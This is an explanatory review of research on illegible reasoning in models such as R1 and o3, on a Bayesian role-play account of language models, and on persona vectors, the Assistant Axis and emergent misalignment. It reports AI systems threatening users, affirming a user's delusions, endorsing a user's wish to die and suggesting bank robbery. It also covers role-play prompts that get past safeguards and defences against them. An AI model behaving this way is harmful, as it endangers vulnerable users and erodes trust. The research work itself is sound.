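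DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote anything like this, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. He thought it unlikely that the models had just lost coherence in long texts, because legibility had little to do with model size.

One experiment tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting off QwQ's reasoning at the first piece with an illegibility score of 6 or more, closing the reasoning section and making the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%, so 40 wrong answers in every 100 would become about 54.

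He also sampled 100 responses from QwQ to every question and measured the correlation between legibility and accuracy. It was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in accuracy. If the odd text were a better language for reasoning, less legible responses to the same question should have been right noticeably more often.

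Jose concluded that the odd text probably helped the models but was no better than English. He favoured an explanation he called vestigial reasoning, in which the tokens carry no reasoning themselves but trigger calculations that do. He suggested that reinforcement learning might act mainly on a few words that move the model from one step to the next and put little pressure on the words around them. Harder problems have more steps, which would fit the finding that models' reasoning is less legible on them.

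### What truncation removes

Commenters on Jose's post pointed out that the truncation test removes too much. Cutting a chain of thought at the nonsense also removes any legible text after it, so accuracy could fall even if the nonsense did nothing. Jose repeated the test with pieces of 500 characters and got similar results. This addresses the loss of legible text in the same piece as the nonsense, but not the loss of legible text that comes later.

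One commenter suggested deleting only the nonsensical words, but Jose replied that models can't reliably identify them. When he asked a version of Claude to explain a sample, it only reported being confused. He had also tried letting QwQ continue reasoning after the cut, but it often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed.

Even a perfect deletion would leave the model with an unfamiliar context. Caleb Biddulph coined the term "vestigial reasoning" for tokens that are of no use to the trained model. He regarded the reasoning of one model, which decided on loan applications, as vestigial. Yet when the model was told to answer immediately, its accuracy dropped from 99.5% to 81.3%, which he thinks was because the situation was unfamiliar. By comparison, a 36% rise in QwQ's wrong answers doesn't look like strong evidence that the illegible text was useful.

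Biddulph suggested fine-tuning the model on chains of thought with the illegible tokens removed, or replaced with dots in case the model needs the extra positions for calculation. After the model had adapted, any remaining drop in performance would show how much the tokens had contributed. Another commenter was 90% confident that a similar experiment would reduce performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for reasoning as illegible as o3's usually is. He had planned such an experiment but never ran it.

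### The same model on another host

A more basic problem was that the illegible text might not have come from R1's weights. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist wrote in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) that he had usually found R1's reasoning fluent, even when it was long. Jose's examples looked to him like random words from the whole vocabulary, and he had seen similar text before when a host ran R1 incorrectly. Such hosting errors could also affect the final answers. o3's strange text looked quite different from Jose's examples because it repeated a small set of words.

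He reran Jose's code on the same questions and changed only the host. Jose's requests had all gone to a company called Targon, which no longer offered R1. Two other hosts remained, Microsoft's Azure and Novita. He used Novita because Azure often returned empty answers, apparently after the model reached its token limit while reasoning.

| | Original run (Targon) | Re-run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
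| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of responses were very illegible, but nostalgebraist calculated 20.3% from the data Jose had shared and couldn't reproduce the higher figure from any of the shared runs. The mean and standard deviation do match the paper, so he probably had the right data. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because no response in the re-run scored above 5. The judge criticized the three responses that scored 5 for repetition and hard-to-follow chemistry, not for gibberish.

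Judging by accuracy, Targon's version seems to have been the faulty one. Of the 60 very illegible responses, 42 were wrong. On questions where Targon's responses had an average score of at least 7, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because almost any other host would look better on questions chosen for Targon's bad responses. The overall fall in incorrect answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, doesn't have this problem.

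Jose had been wary of hosts that quantise models, or store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. But Targon and Novita both appear to have used the same 8-bit format, so quantisation alone can't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare with. Recomputing the probabilities of the odd tokens with the published weights would be a more direct test.

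Jose found the re-run convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have measured each host's accuracy instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is now poor evidence about reinforcement learning, since a server fault could have produced the same difference. Jose thought his QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the choice of host, though he wasn't confident.

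He also argued that the accuracy figures did not show illegible reasoning to be useless, since it could be worse than legible reasoning and still be better than none. nostalgebraist agreed that his re-run had tested only the comparison with legible reasoning, but he suspected that the gibberish was useless.

The grading is another weak point. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that different judge models gave inconsistent scores and that judges seemed to penalise Chinese words that made sense in context. It is also another report of trouble reproducing R1's illegibility. In a separate test, QwQ answered from complete chains of thought supplied to it. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

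Claude's readable reasoning shows that a model can perform very well without strange text, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does by default. Anthropic has said that it used to train the reasoning text directly, and that later models learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. Jose adds that Claude may have had less reinforcement learning on long reasoning than other leading models.

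### When meaningless tokens help

Context refresh and Jose's version of vestigial reasoning both require that meaningless tokens can help a model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They asked 13 models to multiply, solve nested arithmetic problems and count the variables in code, all without writing out any reasoning. Before the answer, they inserted filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem.

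With ten worked examples in the prompt, counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 percentage points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either.

The paper reports a largest improvement of 13 points, although its results also include a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. The 13-point figure presumably excludes that result because the researchers couldn't insert filler into Opus 4.6's responses. The model had to write its own filler, which can affect which responses are compared.

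The best kind of filler depended on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no examples but raised it when the prompt had ten. For Qwen3.5-397B, lists of apparently irrelevant words, such as animals and fruits, reduced multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

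Baherwani and colleagues also studied Qwen3-235B's hidden states on the variable-counting task, where animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. They ran the model with the Fibonacci filler but replaced the hidden states at the filler positions with those from the animal filler. Replacing them in the first 31 of the model's 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference between the two fillers. Changing only one position wasn't enough.

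Filler can help even if the model doesn't work on the problem while reading the filler. On multiplication without examples, it still helped when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from attending to the question, so those tokens' hidden states couldn't contain any work on the problem. The benefit may have come from a change in position or in how the model distributed its attention.

They then used reinforcement learning to see whether Qwen3-235B would learn to use filler better. The model could write any filler, and only the answer tokens received credit. On multiplication, it settled on military alphabet words, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. But the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was only about one percentage point higher than without filler, and the advantage did not persist when they tested the trained model.

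In this controlled example, training created strong preferences for particular words that brought little benefit. This makes the by-product explanation of o3's vocabulary more plausible, though the set-up was quite different. Ordinary GRPO would also credit odd words directly, which should make such preferences easier to acquire. The experiments don't rule out that odd words help o3, since they tested short fillers on simple problems, not odd words in the middle of long reasoning.

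### o3's own words in a prompt

In an informal experiment, a user asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku and scattered o3's own odd words, such as "disclaim", "marinade" and "vantage", through the request. o3 designed the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user replaced them with other unrelated words, such as "glitch" and "quantum", o3 commented on the odd text and the words influenced its response. o3 might have responded to its own odd words too if they had a settled meaning. The user suggested that they might work as padding that moves o3's hidden states in some simple direction.

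A second person reran the prompt with "glitch" and "quantum" and found only a passing mention of a "glitchy feel". A glitch-themed sudoku is also easier to imagine than a disclaim-themed one. Both people read summaries of the reasoning, which could have left out o3's comments on the words. These few conversations can't establish that o3 treats its own vocabulary specially.

Another user asked o3 to work out what a string of its own odd words meant. o3 looked for hidden messages in their initials, word lengths and synonyms. Then it began writing the same kind of text, repeating one 14-word phrase 14 times before adding "(lol)" and trying another approach. It never remarked that it was producing the same words it was trying to interpret. This is evidence against the idea that the words are a private language that o3 can read and explain. But OpenAI's models keep reasoning and user messages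 in separately marked channels, so a word could have an effect in o3's reasoning that it doesn't have in a prompt.

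## Role-play as inference about who is speaking

How likely a word is depends a great deal on whose text the model is continuing. "Marinade" is rare in almost everything people write but was common in o3's reasoning, and "avast" would be bizarre in a letter from a bank but not from a pirate in a children's story. On one popular account, a language model in effect estimates from the context what kind of speaker is writing, then predicts what that speaker would write next, so strange text becomes probable when the context suggests a speaker who would write it.

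### A sum over speakers

Let $z$ stand for the speaker. The probability that the token or phrase $x$ comes next is then an average over all possible speakers:

$$p(x \mid \text{context}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \text{context})\; p(x \mid \text{context}, z)$$

The first factor is the weight of each speaker, given the text so far. This weight is only a probability, though researchers often call it the model's belief. The second factor is how likely that speaker is to produce $x$ at this point. A "speaker" can also be a genre or a kind of document.

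Suppose an odd character starts with a weight of 0.1% and uses a certain phrase 30% of the time, while nobody else uses it at all. The phrase then has a probability of 0.03%. Now add context in which every token is twice as likely to come from the odd character as from anyone else:

| Tokens of context | Weight of the odd character | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
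| 10 | 51% | 15% |
| 15 | 97% | 29% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 30% |

Ten tokens multiply the odds by 1,024, from 1:999 to slightly better than even. The phrase becomes about 500 times as probable, a gain of 6.4 nats in log-odds, even though the character's habits haven't changed.

The phrase's probability never passes 30%, however long the context is, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The account can therefore explain a strange token with a probability of 0.99 only if some speaker would use it at that point at least 99% of the time, and even very eccentric characters are rarely so predictable.

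### The model's own words as evidence

Words that the model samples go into the context and count as evidence about the speaker, just like words from the user. Suppose other speakers use the odd phrase one time in a million. If the model samples it by chance at the very start, the phrase still supplies 12.6 nats of evidence for the odd character. That character's odds rise by a factor of 300,000, and its weight rises from 0.1% to 99.7%. This is one way a single improbable token could lead to a long stretch of strange text that the model rates as likely.

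Sampling doesn't favour the odd character on average, though. If we average the character's new weight over every token the model might sample, we get the old weight back:

$$\sum_x p(x \mid \text{context})\, p(z \mid \text{context}, x) = \sum_x p(z \mid \text{context})\, p(x \mid \text{context}, z) = p(z \mid \text{context})$$

When a model updates correctly and samples from its full distribution, the probability it gives to an odd character is a martingale, which means that the expected probability after the next token equals the current one. If that probability starts at one in a thousand and the text eventually makes the speaker clear, about one conversation in a thousand ends with the odd character. The model's own sampling therefore can't produce a strange persona more often than the starting probability implies.

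A systematic drift must have some other cause. The user's messages can cause one, since the model doesn't sample them. The sampling settings can too. Suppose two speakers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each would next say a word that the other never uses. At temperature 0.5, the model picks the first speaker's word 69% of the time instead of 60%, and that one word settles who is speaking. The network may also update the speakers' probabilities incorrectly.

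### From worked examples to characters

Part of this account comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with first explaining this as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

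Their theory treats every training document as the product of a hidden concept, which determines how the text tends to proceed. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out the concept from the first few sentences. The same ability helps it continue a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's top prediction for the next word was "Polish".

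No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so this prompt is very improbable text. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work. Each example provides evidence for the right concept over its rivals, while the unnatural joins between examples introduce errors. If the evidence outweighs the errors for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially as examples are added. With 3 nats of evidence per example and at most 2 nats of error, each example lowers a rival's log-odds by at least 1 nat, so 14 examples reduce its odds by a factor of more than a million. The theorem gives no guarantee if the errors could be as large as the evidence.

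The proof helps explain how a model could become confident about the speaker in a context that nobody would write. But it assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept is in that distribution. In small experiments with artificial text, both transformers and an older kind of network learned from examples in the prompt, and this depended crucially on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger models learned better from the prompt than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

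*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies a similar idea to chatbots. A simple chatbot starts with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would write. The conversation then adds to the original description or overrides it, so a user can unintentionally move the chatbot into a different role.

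They use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for one in 2023. Fiction contains many rejected lovers and many machines that turn on people to protect themselves. When a conversation starts to resemble one of those stories, the corresponding character's lines become more likely.

The model hasn't settled on one character in advance, so comparing it to an actor who has learned a part is slightly misleading. Shanahan and colleagues therefore also describe the model as a simulator, an idea they take from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. The simulator is the model together with the sampling procedure, and it produces the characters. On this view, the model gives different probabilities to the polite assistant and to a threatening character that appears after a strange prompt, and neither is its true self.

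They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. It never chose one, unless it wrote its choice down somewhere, such as in a hidden chain of thought. Regenerating a strange reply from the same context could similarly reveal whether the model had settled on one odd character or was spreading probability over several kinds of speaker.

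Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the characters exist as distinct objects inside the network. They also limit their argument to base models, which have only been pretrained, and say it is unclear how well the argument applies after reinforcement learning.

### Coins that stop looking random

Coin flips are much simpler than characters, and researchers can use them to watch a model's predictions change one token at a time. For *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 models lists of flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. They then added up the probabilities the models gave to all the six-flip continuations that kept to the pattern. Only three of the 64 possible continuations do, so a fair coin would produce one of them 4.7% of the time.

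The models' predictions looked random with little context, but with more, one model switched sharply to continuing the pattern with near certainty. An earlier model changed more gradually on the longer patterns, and its predictions never became certain. In a second task, the prompt asked whether the flips came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. GPT-3.5 gave "random" a high probability up to some sequence length, which varied with the pattern, and then quickly switched to giving "non-random" a high probability.

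The researchers took the sharpness as a sign that the model selects the best hypothesis instead of averaging over several. In the odd-character example, selection would raise the phrase's probability from almost nothing to 30% as soon as the character became the most probable speaker, whereas averaging would give 15% at that point.

The curves are weaker evidence for selection than they seem. A flip that fits the pattern is twice as likely under the pattern as under a fair coin, so each one adds 0.69 nats of evidence for the pattern. Raising the pattern's weight from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 nats, or between six and seven flips. Averaging therefore also produces a fairly abrupt S-shaped curve.

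Copying by induction heads is another possible cause, but it explains the answers about randomness less easily, because "random" isn't the next item in a list of flips. When two versions of ChatGPT had to imitate a coin weighted towards tails, most of their sequences ended up repeating "Tails". Copying could explain this, and so could inference, if the models inferred from the early flips that the coin always landed on tails.

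### Beliefs in the hidden states

If a network tracks who is speaking, its activations should contain that information. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests a very simple version of this, using text generated by small artificial sources that are each always in one of a few hidden states.

One source writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next. After seeing a 1, the reader should give the random digit a weight of two thirds and the 0 a weight of one third. After a second 1, the next digit must be 0. In general, if the row vector $\eta$ lists the weights of the source's states, an ideal reader who sees token $x$ changes them to

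$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities that the source writes $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new weights add up to one.

For a source with three states, each set of weights on them is a point in a triangle. One source was designed so that the points an ideal reader would visit form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this source's output and found a linear map from its 64-number hidden states to the triangle that reproduced the fractal.

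Such a map might produce the desired shape from almost any data, so they shuffled which point belonged to which text. The fractal then collapsed to a dot in the centre. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked on the rest, and the fractal emerged gradually during training.

In another source, several different sets of the ideal reader's weights led to the same next-token prediction, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its hidden states closely matched distances between the weights ($R^2 = 0.95$), but poorly matched differences between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This information was spread over several layers. If large models work the same way, their hidden states could reflect a change of speaker before it affects the next word, and the logit lens might miss it at that stage.

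Large models may not work the same way. These sources had three to five states and at most three tokens. A hidden state couldn't hold a weight for every possible speaker of English, so a language model would have to compress these weights. Shai and colleagues suggest that different users are like separate sources, and that a model must infer both who the user is and where that user is in the conversation. They didn't test this, or whether the network uses these representations to update its predictions.

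### Prompting and steering on one scale

The belief account also applies to interventions inside a model. In *Belief Dynamics*, Bigelow and colleagues added a term for steering to their formula for the log-odds of a persona $c$ against its absence $c'$:

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ is the steering strength. The constants $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how strongly the model responds to the examples and the steering.

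The researchers asked the model whether it would make a particular statement, such as one expressing contempt for other people. The example answers were those a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would give, and the researchers measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. That answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model couldn't match the persona just by repeating an earlier answer. The steering direction was the average difference in hidden states between the persona's answers and the opposite ones.

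Within a moderate range, equal increases in steering added about equal amounts to the log-odds. The persona becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side reaches zero, which requires

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. With made-up values of $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a persona that starts at 0.1% needs 48 examples. Steering that adds 2 nats cuts this to 24. A fixed push can therefore have little visible effect on its own but make a big difference to a model that is already close to the crossing point.

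The predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.91 for a Qwen model and 0.97 for a Gemma model. The formula also fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model well (a correlation of 0.98 across all settings), although this model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to have, such as an interest in science.

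These numbers are impressive for such a short formula, but the test was easier than it sounds because the researchers held out steering strengths, not personas. The formula mostly had to fill in gaps on curves it had already been fitted to. It fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and it covers only one persona at a time. Very strong steering broke the pattern and moved the answers back towards 50%. In one other small model, steering had no clear effect.

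The researchers describe examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior, because steering has the same effect whatever the prompt contains. This description is reasonable, but the formula only adds their effects together, so a good fit can't show that the network processes them differently. A good fit does support the narrower claim that both act on a single quantity.

### A speaker for every output

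We can always make the account fit by inventing a speaker. For the story model that wrote "ru" to the end, we could propose a character who says only "ru". The sum over speakers would still hold, because it is a rule of probability that holds for any variable $z$, so it doesn't rule anything out by itself.

But a real character has more than one habit. Suppose the odd character has five unrelated habits and shows each one half the time, while each habit turns up in 1% of all text. If the habits were independent, all five would appear together once in ten billion texts. If a character with a weight of 0.1% is responsible, they appear together about once in 32,000. Someone who describes a persona beforehand is therefore making a risky prediction that its other habits will appear along with the strange phrase. If the persona explains only the phrase, it is just another name for the phrase. Even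 a strong pattern of shared habits might come from a common topic or genre, but those are also values that $z$ can take.

A harder objection is that networks don't have to compute the sum. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study that argued that in-context learning in language models isn't Bayesian, because the models violated the martingale property. *AutoElicit* itself treats whether the learning is Bayesian as something to check for each task. In *Belief Dynamics*, further examples have a diminishing effect, which also suggests a departure from Bayesian learning, because a simple Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent would gain the same amount from each.

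The output layer suggests a specific way to get the sum wrong. A final hidden state halfway between two others gives logits halfway between theirs. Suppose a context is equally likely to come from a sailor or an accountant:

| Word | Sailor | Accountant | Correct average | Halfway hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anchor | 90% | 0.0001% | 45% | 0.9% |
| invoice | 0.0001% | 90% | 45% | 0.9% |
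| log | 10% | 10% | 10% | 98% |

The correct average leaves "log" at 10%. The halfway state makes it nearly certain, because it is the only word to which both speakers give more than a tiny probability. A network can avoid this error, since its earlier layers can calculate a final state that gives the right average. But if it sometimes fails to do so, it would give high probability to text that belongs to no speaker, and it would be a mistake to look for a hidden character behind that text.

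Defenders can reply that the account describes behaviour and needn't describe the calculation, which is roughly Shanahan and colleagues' position. A formula that predicts when a persona will take over is useful even if its terms don't correspond to anything in the network. But we can't use such a formula to work out which part of the network to change. Measurements of persona directions in the hidden states are a better guide to that.

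An abrupt rise in a phrase's probability also does little to distinguish copying from a change of persona, because anything that adds to the log-odds at a steady rate produces an abrupt change in probability, and both can do this. If the model has inferred a new speaker, a context in the character's style should make the phrase more likely even before it has appeared, whereas an induction head can raise its probability only when the context contains an earlier copy.

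### Characters after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning complicates the account without making it useless. If the original model is a mixture of speakers, Tan and colleagues' formula for preference training implies a new weight for each one:

$$p_+(z) \propto p(z)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid z\right]$$

The expectation is over the responses $y$ that the speaker would give. With $\beta = 0.1$, a character whose responses all earn 0.69 more reward than every other character's gains 6.9 nats, enough to raise its probability from 0.1% to about 50%. OpenAI's reward for a playful personality may have worked partly like this, by favouring a kind of speaker who happened to like goblins.

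o3's vocabulary is harder to explain in this way. Nobody in the training data is likely to have written "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", so there was no existing speaker for the reward to favour. The new meanings of words such as "watchers" are also hard to trace to an existing speaker. It is simpler to suppose that training changed how an existing speaker writes, $p(x \mid \text{context}, z)$, than that the model switched to a different one. We could call the result a new character that reinforcement learning created, but the name would add nothing unless that character also had habits we hadn't already seen.

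## Evidence that models represent the character they are playing

Almost any output could have come from some speaker, so the role-play account needs evidence from inside the model. If a network represents who is speaking, its hidden states should differ consistently between characters, even when they answer the same question. Researchers have found such differences in several open models and have changed a model's apparent character by editing its hidden states.

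### Subtracting one set of answers from another

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, and starts from a short description of a trait. As VentureBeat explains, software turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, such as telling the model that it is an evil AI or a helpful one, and writes questions to go with them. The model answers under both instructions. A second model scores the answers, so that researchers can discard those that didn't follow the instruction. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the hidden states over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

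$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ is the average without it. Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so information about the topic should mostly cancel, but everything else that the instructions changed remains in $v$. For example, if the evil answers are also more theatrical, $v$ will be partly a direction for theatrical writing.

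To measure the trait in a new response, researchers project its hidden states onto the direction by computing $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. To steer the model, they add the direction while it writes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the rule

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. With $c = 0.1$, the push is a tenth as long as the hidden state itself. At the last layer, it would change the logit of token $w$ by $c\mu\,(u_w \cdot v)/\lVert v \rVert$, so doubling the push would double the change in nats. Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, and the later layers can then transform the push in more complicated ways.

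*Persona Vectors* tested the method on two open chat models, Qwen 2.5 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). According to The Decoder, adding the "evil" direction produced unethical answers, adding the sycophancy direction produced extravagant flattery, and adding the hallucination direction made a model invent a recipe for Martian soup. The method also worked for politeness, humour and apathy. Extracting a direction takes little data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who followed the same protocol, used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for a total of 100 answers per persona.

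To find out when these directions form, the researchers extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end.

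The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but that is far above chance for vectors with this many dimensions. Directions from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model. These results fit the idea that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects among them. They don't show that the model was using the directions before anyone added them.

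### A map of 275 roles

Chat models usually answer as a helpful assistant. To see how that character relates to others, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate, a ghost and a hive. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, for a total of 1,200 responses. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from the responses that stayed in character to get a vector for each role.

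They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among the roles. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. When the models answered normally, their hidden states were very close to the consultants' end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other directions.

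Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average hidden state when answering normally minus its average over all the roles. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to take on non-human identities. When steered much further, Gemma and Llama switched to mystical, theatrical prose. For example, Gemma described itself as the gavel and the scale of justice when playing a judge.

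Neither the questions nor the roles called for this particular kind of strange speech. One possible reason for it is that the axis is the difference between the assistant and the average of many roles, and an average that includes ghosts, prophets and bards may sound like an oracle. Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had only been pretrained, using the axis from their chat versions. Pushing towards the assistant made the models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in spiritual terms. Some of the contrast between helpful professionals and mystics therefore existed before chat training.

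### Conversations that drift

Ordinary conversation can also move a model out of character, much as steering does. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested model stayed close to its usual position on the axis during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. It tended to move furthest when users disclosed something painful or demanded to know what it experienced.

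In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first but eventually assured the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." In other conversations, models encouraged isolated and distressed users to withdraw further, and one endorsed a user's apparent wish to die.

A model's role seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on evidence accumulated over the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the content of that message predicted the model's position on the axis well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted the change since its previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). If the model accumulated evidence about its role one message at a time, each message should predict that change. Users write each message in response to the conversation so far, so the test doesn't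 fully isolate the effect of the latest message. But the model's position also moved back when the conversation returned to ordinary subjects. After a user had told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, a few ordinary requests for explanations returned it to the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis $v$, scaled here to length 1:

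$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 5, a hidden state with a projection of 7 is left unchanged, and one with a projection of 2 has 3 units of $v$ added to bring it up to 5. This method, called activation capping, was applied at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the minimum set near the assistant's usual projection.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Before capping, 65% to 89% of these prompts had worked, so many would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on the same kinds of test, so the reduction may be slightly overstated. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions and Llama recognised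 the signs of distress.

Capping is better evidence than steering away from the assistant because it undoes a change that arose without intervention. But the axis measures distance from the assistant, not malice. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet only the demon often gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or the most capable models, and their simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

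### Bad car advice and bank robbery

Training can also move a model away from its usual character, sometimes by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that such models can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so they haven't simply lost their safeguards.

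Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, money and other subjects. One version of GPT-4o, trained only on wrong answers about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

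Treating the model as a mixture of speakers shows how this could happen. Suppose an ordinary assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, a malicious character does so 50% of the time, and the malicious character starts with a weight of 0.1%. Insecure code then has a probability of about 1%. If training raises the character's weight to 90%, the probability becomes 45% and the surprisal falls by 3.8 nats, although neither speaker's behavior has changed. If the same character suggests a crime in 40% of its answers about money, and the assistant never does, the same training raises the probability of such a suggestion from 0.04% to 36%.

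But training could reach the same loss by making the assistant a careless programmer and changing nothing else, so the loss alone doesn't determine which change the network makes.

Wang and colleagues looked for the answer with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's hidden states for pretraining text, so that its 2.1 million features would describe what the model had learned before any chat training. They compared each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 features that had strengthened. Ten stood out for causing malicious answers while leaving most of the text coherent.

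The most effective feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, and to chat prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. The tokens whose output vectors best matched its direction included "killing", "attackers" and "executions". Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers much less malicious.

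The feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every normal one. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no malicious answers to the test questions. Malicious answers appeared when bad examples made up between 25% and 75% of the total, depending on the subject.

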